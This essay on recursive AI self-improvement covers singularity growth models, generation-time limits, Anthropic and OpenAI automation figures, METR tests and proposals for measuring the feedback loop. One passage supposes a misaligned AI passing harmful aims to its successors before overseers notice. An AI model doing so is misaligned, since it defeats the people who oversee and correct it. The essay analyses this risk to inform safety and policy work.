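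A simplified case with two fields shows why the network matters. Suppose that doubling research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency in one field and 0.4 doublings of chip performance in the other. If AI does only the software research, doubling the AI workforce leads to just 0.7 further doublings, and progress slows. If AI does only the chip research, the figure is 0.4, and progress slows too. But if AI does both, better software and better chips together add 1.1 doublings to the workforce, and because this is more than one, progress can keep accelerating.

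Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This can happen even if some loops are less automated than others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other research led to a singularity within six years.

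This date is much less well supported than the condition. The simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research, which is much of what sceptics doubt, and it sets the strength of the loops from recent trends. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as r, but this finding doesn't show how quickly automation will happen.

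### Accelerating without reaching infinity

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord, in his paper of August 2026, shows that this is only a consequence of raising A to a power. Consider instead

dA/dt = A × log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising as A does, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after 1.39 and 100 million after 2.08. The number of zeros doubles every 0.69 units, but A is finite at every date.

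Adding up the time that each doubling takes shows whether growth is singular:

| dA/dt | Time for the nth doubling is roughly proportional to | Total time for infinitely many doublings | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (it stays the same) | Infinite | No |
| A × log A | 1/n | Infinite | No |
| A × (log A)² | 1/n² | Finite | Yes |
| A² | 1/2ⁿ | Finite | Yes |

In the second row, the doubling times shrink toward zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, eventually passes any number. Shrinking doubling times therefore lead to a singularity only if they shrink quickly enough for their total to be finite.

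The number of AI researchers, A, could grow at a rate of A × log A if they learned a little from one another's work, so that each one's contribution grew with log A. Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003. It gives growth between exponential and singular, which very few equations do in this continuous model. Replacing A × log A with A^1.001, for example, would make growth singular, and replacing it with A^0.999 would make growth slower than exponential. Ord says he would have regarded the case as an interesting footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long each round of improvement takes.

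### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, a better training method has no effect on the AIs doing the research until someone uses it to train them. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the "generation time", a term also used for nuclear chain reactions and the spread of disease.

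Suppose A starts at 1. In the continuous model, with dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite at time 1. If A instead grows in rounds, each adding A² to it, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is much faster than exponential, but if each round takes a year, A is still finite after any number of years, because a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't produce an infinite total.

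In this example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though the generation time doesn't. The first round takes 12 months and doubles A. The fifth also takes 12 months but multiplies A by 1,807, which is one doubling every 1.1 months. Someone who tracked only the doubling time could easily mistake this for an approaching singularity.

Rounds can also get shorter as machines become faster. Ord's singularity theorem covers this case. When improvement happens in rounds, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

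1. Infinitely many rounds take a finite total time.
2. The gains from successive rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so the gain by then is finite. If the second fails, A never passes some finite level, however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before some finite date, and together they take A past every finite level.

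Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. Ord compares two loops whose rounds get shorter. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, but adds only 1/n to A. The second loop reaches a singularity at about time 101, while the first never does because its rounds take infinitely long in total.

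But if A starts at 1 in both loops, by time 2.1 it has 620 digits in the first and is only about 3 in the second. Halfway to the second loop's singularity, A has still only reached about 70 in that loop. We can therefore infer very little from the presence of a singularity about which process would be more powerful, or more dangerous, in any period that people would live through.

The theorem makes a literal singularity much less likely. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while improving the method for the first stage of training a language model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software that organises its work in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also changed. Eth and Davidson considered AI that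 shortened its own training but did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

The result also holds when research is not divided into rounds. In a continuous model where the rate of improvement depends on A's value some time earlier, a fixed delay prevents a singularity, and a changing delay allows one only if it shrinks to zero quickly enough. Super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity is impossible in the standard equation and rare in other continuous models without a delay, but it is the normal form of super-exponential growth when each round of research takes time.

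### What happens at the shortest possible round

Yudkowsky's example of a speed explosion shows how much difference a minimum generation time makes. Its rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, each doubling the researchers' speed, and infinitely many are over by month 48. Now suppose instead that no round can take less than one month:

| Round | Without a minimum, ends in month | With a one-month minimum, ends in month | Speed afterwards |
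|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 times |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 4 times |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 8 times |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 16 times |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 32 times |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 64 times |
| 7 | 47.63 | 48.5 | 128 times |

At month 48, when the unlimited model reaches infinity, the researchers in the limited model are 64 times as fast as they were originally. Their speed then doubles every month. This is ordinary exponential growth, but by month 60 it makes them about 262,000 times as fast as they were originally.

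| Shortest possible round | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Not defined |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |

All three minimums prevent a singularity, but they lead to very different futures. Forethought's estimate of about three months to train a new model would put the example in the third row. The difference between a one-month and a six-month minimum matters more than the difference between a one-month minimum and a literal singularity, since no physical machine could become infinitely fast.

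The example assumes that each round brings the same proportional gain, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each round instead added the same absolute amount, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. If β were large, the gains might shrink and progress could slow well before then.

Ord describes a likely course with four phases. Progress is exponential while people do all the research, then super-exponential while AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. On this account, the super-exponential phase, which looks most like an approaching singularity, is a transition between two steady rates of growth.

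Self-improvement might stop far below the greatest possible intelligence. The best neural network might be much worse than the best possible program for the same chips, and no amount of thinking can replace information missing from the training data. Different intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels. Anyone predicting how the resulting machines would behave shouldn't assume that they would be perfectly rational or know everything.

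### What measurements can show

The two versions of the worked example are identical for the first 46.5 months. Even with perfect measurements of every round until then, researchers couldn't know whether the next round would take three weeks or a month. The first case leads to infinity at month 48, and the second to a 64-fold increase. Ord argues more generally that a singularity depends on how growth behaves at every level of A, including levels that no machine has reached. Measurements over a finite period therefore can't confirm or exclude a singularity unless researchers also know the form of the equation.

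Accelerating growth doesn't confirm a singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, capability would still be finite at every date. Slow growth doesn't exclude a singularity either, since a later discovery could shorten each round of self-improvement or make the gains larger.

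Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about testing. They calculate the exponent of growth from records that companies already keep, such as benchmark scores and power use. The exponent is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. Growth is singular if the exponent stays above some fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.1. They say operators could use the exponent to certify a system as safe or to decide when to shut it down.

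Jafari and colleagues' mathematics requires the condition to hold at every later level of capability, which past records can't show. The exponent also depends on where the scale starts. If a system's score is 1 and growing exponentially, the exponent is 1. Adding 9 points to every score raises the exponent to 10 without changing the system. They treat adding a constant as harmless, although it could trigger a false alarm in their test.

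The proposed limits on power and computing are a better way to rule out a singularity. A strict limit also applies to future systems, so it can prevent unlimited growth even if nobody knows the right equation, as long as the limit is low enough and people keep enforcing it.

Measurement still has some use. Ord counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He suggests also tracking whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. Governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their main training stages take. These figures would be easier to interpret than most capability scores because time is measured in the same units at every company.

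A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested studying what prevents AI from doing the remaining research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty continuing to learn after training. This would help researchers judge whether the loop could run without people. To measure the returns once it did, they would still need experiments like those the post recommends.

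### A tenfold speed-up

The risks don't depend on a singularity, or even on continued acceleration. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there. Progress would follow a curve of the same shape as before, but each year would bring what used to take a decade. Ord warns that even this could be dangerously fast.

A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth two and a half years of earlier progress, and could be much harder to catch. Each new model could be much more capable than the last, giving society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. If a system with harmful aims helped to build its successors, it might pass those aims on before anyone noticed. And if safety research and public decisions did not speed up too, AI would advance as much during a six-month safety review as it used to in five years.

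## What AI research has shown so far

The growth models leave open whether the self-improvement loop exists yet and how strong it is. AI companies can partly measure this, because they now use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures, but they mostly measured themselves.

The answer also depends on what counts as a loop. Two researchers complained in a note for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or only AI that improves itself without people. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in the first sense but not in the last.

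### What the companies count

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code, whereas estimates of 90 per cent or more from Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from automatic tools.

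Lines of code are a poor measure of who did the thinking. An engineer might spend a week deciding what a program should do and then have Claude write it in an hour, and a line count would credit Claude with the whole program.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

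By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* puts the starting point at 1 per cent in March, but this barely changes the trend.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which it used its own models to rate. The models might overrate AI's contribution, and the index could rise because employees began describing their work differently. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to internal data as its employees have. The evaluators could then repeat the ratings.

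Even an accurate index of who does the work would not measure how fast research goes. If Claude led a quarter of all tasks but everyone still waited for the same experiments to finish, research would be no faster.

In early September 2026 OpenAI also gave an update on its efforts to automate research, according to Ghaffary. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that daily spending on AI by the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At the August rate, a researcher would spend $150,000 in 250 working days. Willison guesses that spending jumped when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily, but spending could rise much faster than discoveries do.

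### Eight times the code, less than twice the speed

Anthropic's figures get smaller as they come closer to measuring research progress.

| What Anthropic measured | Effect of AI | How it measured this |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Count of lines |
| Researchers' output, March 2026 | About 4 times what they would produce without AI | Median estimate from 130 employees |
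| Pace of AI research, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast | The company's own judgement |

Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects the true value of the second was somewhat below 4. The third figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

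There is good reason to distrust the employees' estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People may also count work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

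The second and third figures could both be right. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast at tasks that take up 60 per cent of a project's time, and leaves the other 40 per cent unchanged. The project then takes 55 per cent of the original time, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into one such bottleneck because engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

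METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The absence of any work at AL5 is therefore only slight evidence that the loop is weak. If people still had to make one short decision in each project but AI did nearly everything else, progress could be very fast.

### Easy gains and hard ones

Claude's best results come from tasks with a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

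METR's test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gave a very different result. Contestants had already cut the training time by a factor of 33 through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the program and let each spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human contestants needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each further 1 per cent gain. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for enough human work to gain about 4 per cent.

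The two tests differ mainly in how many easy improvements were left. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging apples. The robot fills baskets quickly in an untouched orchard but adds little where people have already picked the lower branches. Frontier AI companies employ many people to improve their training methods, so their programs probably resemble the speedrun more than Anthropic's test. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a gain in real training speed.

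Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended problem, how to use a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions on a scale where 0 per cent was the weak model's performance and 100 per cent was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. Claude agents reached 97 per cent, using $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work, about ten times what two people work in a normal week.

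The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is more than they do in a speed test, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A method that works only on small models does not strengthen the loop unless someone can adapt it to larger ones.

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

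The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments when they had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, but it still relies on Claude to judge Claude's choices.

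Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse at choosing goals than at carrying out experiments, but argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, are years apart. If so, AI could speed up research considerably without good judgement. But the more experiments AI can run, the more it matters which ones people choose, because each uses scarce chips.

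### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how much AI would have to help its developers for progress to keep accelerating even if they added no more people or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on three quantities:

1. **The return to research:** how many times the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles for each doubling of research effort.
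2. **The help from AI:** how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. **The gain in capability:** how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

The strength of the loop is the product of these quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is above 1. For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each doubling of effort brings one doubling of efficiency. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a rise of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort for each point.

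They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated, the gain is about 9 per cent for each point. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough".

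The real figure could be much lower. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If people's work has a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold gain in it raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent for each point. The employees were also rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16-point gap may be the wrong one to use.

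But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

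The threshold is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have been improving. Putting other estimates that the paper cites into the same formula gives very different answers:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed for each point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the authors' choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
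| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the conclusion reverses. These estimates don't all cover the same parts of training, so they are not equally suitable. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If the same progress took more effort, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

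The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold. It is mainly useful for identifying which measurements would change the answer. In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

### How an acceleration could stop

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it because some parts of an AI system have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Agents that are very good at this kind of work could cause a burst of progress that ends when the code reaches the maximum.

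Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they make any difference. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. If computing power is 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more without extra computing power. Studies suggest that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones, so real progress may partly work this way. A company could then automate its algorithm research completely and still have to wait for new data centres to benefit from it.

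Progress could also be real but narrow. It is easy to test whether a new version of an algorithm runs faster, and much of mathematics and programming is similarly easy to check. AI could improve rapidly at these tasks, and so at improving its own algorithms, while improving slowly at work without a clear test of success. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might improve few of the abilities that determine the course of human history.

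Money could strengthen the loop instead, as in Davidson and colleagues' model. This already happens inside individual AI companies, which spend the revenue from better models on chips, data and researchers, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the whole economy. Fast progress is therefore hard to interpret, since some of it comes from ordinary growth in spending.

### What researchers expect

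Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about these possibilities in August and September 2025. They report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

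These proportions probably don't hold for AI researchers in general. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 86 per cent did not take part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as self-improvement and eight through related conference workshops. The other ten came through personal contacts, including people connected with an AI safety training programme, and recommendations from earlier participants. People who find the subject silly would be less likely to be found in these ways or to agree to an hour's interview, though the interviewers did ask participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

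The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Eleven participants worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen progress firsthand and watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The split therefore results partly from who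 works where, and neither group is impartial.

Participants agreed more about the obstacles. Sixteen doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, and eleven mentioned limited computing power. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce many ideas. Anthropic later found strong execution and weaker judgement, which is close to what these participants described.

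The definition given to participants makes their answers harder to use. It described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth. But exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so one participant could have pictured a steady growth rate and another a rising one. In Field and colleagues' study, one author also identified the themes and Claude classified each person's position, but no second person checked the coding.

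Forecasts of specific events are easier to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 on the growth rate of effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more computing power. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that this rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

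These forecasts don't necessarily conflict. If an AI system could build its successor, but only at about the speed of a human team, Clark would be right and growth would not triple. The METR question comes closer to testing for an explosion, but companies could also pass its threshold by buying far more chips.

### Telling a loop from ordinary help

Even without a self-sustaining loop, a very good AI tool could reach many of the milestones that interviewees proposed, such as completing 40-hour projects, writing 10,000 correct lines of code or making researchers ten times as productive. A one-time tenfold gain would make progress faster, but the pace would not keep rising.

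*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a measure like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It compares how much each AI improvement helps produce the next one with how much harder the next one has become. Only help that reaches the next model counts, so if AI agents produce a hundred good ideas and the company has time to test and use only ten, the other ninety don't count.

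As a simplified example, suppose a laboratory makes an unexpected gain of 1 unit. If the number is 0.8, that gain leads to a further 0.8 units in the next round, then 0.64, then 0.51. These extra gains shrink towards zero and add up to 4 units, so the feedback turns the original gain of 1 unit into a total of 5 but does not sustain itself. If the number is 1.1, the extra gains are 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33 units, and they keep growing as long as the number stays above 1.

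A large effect therefore doesn't show that the number is above 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number always stays below 1, yet AI's help brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by 22 years. Burtsev chose the scenario's values for illustration, partly to match expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, so these gains are not forecasts.

A small effect doesn't show that the number is below 1 either. If the number is 1.1 and each round takes six months, an extra gain takes more than three and a half years to double, however much the company spends. Ordinary growth in staff and chips could easily hide the gain in the meantime.

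Measuring one company might also give the wrong answer. Suppose two companies each turn a gain of 1 unit into 0.8 units of further progress, and the other learns enough from the same gain to make another 0.3. Neither can sustain the loop alone, but together they turn each unit into 1.1, so the gains grow. Publishing papers, hiring each other's employees and using the same tools could all have this effect.

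| Observation | Ordinary help | Self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all the code | Possible | Possible |
| AI leads most research tasks | Possible | Possible |
| Progress speeds up while staff and computing power grow | Possible | Possible |
| Progress speeds up once, then keeps a steady pace | Expected | Not expected |
| Progress keeps speeding up with staff and computing power held constant | Not expected | Expected |

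Anthropic's automation figures belong in the first two rows. They show that AI now does much of the work of building AI, which is one necessary part of the loop. Testing whether the last row is true would require a company to stop hiring and buying chips for a year, which no company is likely to do.

A company could run a smaller experiment when it finishes a new model. It could give the new model to a random half of its research teams and let the rest keep the old one, with the same computing budget for every team. After three months, the difference in useful results would show how much one step in capability helps research. Repeating this with each model would show whether the help was growing faster than the remaining problems were getting harder. The hard part would be judging which results are useful, and the teams would have to avoid sharing what they found.

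As a cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. Companies could also publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. Most of these numbers already exist inside the companies or would be easy to collect.

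Outsiders may soon depend on such reports. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to restrict models that could speed up AI research to internal use, and only four expected a public release. The latest public model could then be well behind the one doing the research, and a self-improvement loop could become self-sustaining before any public benchmark showed it.
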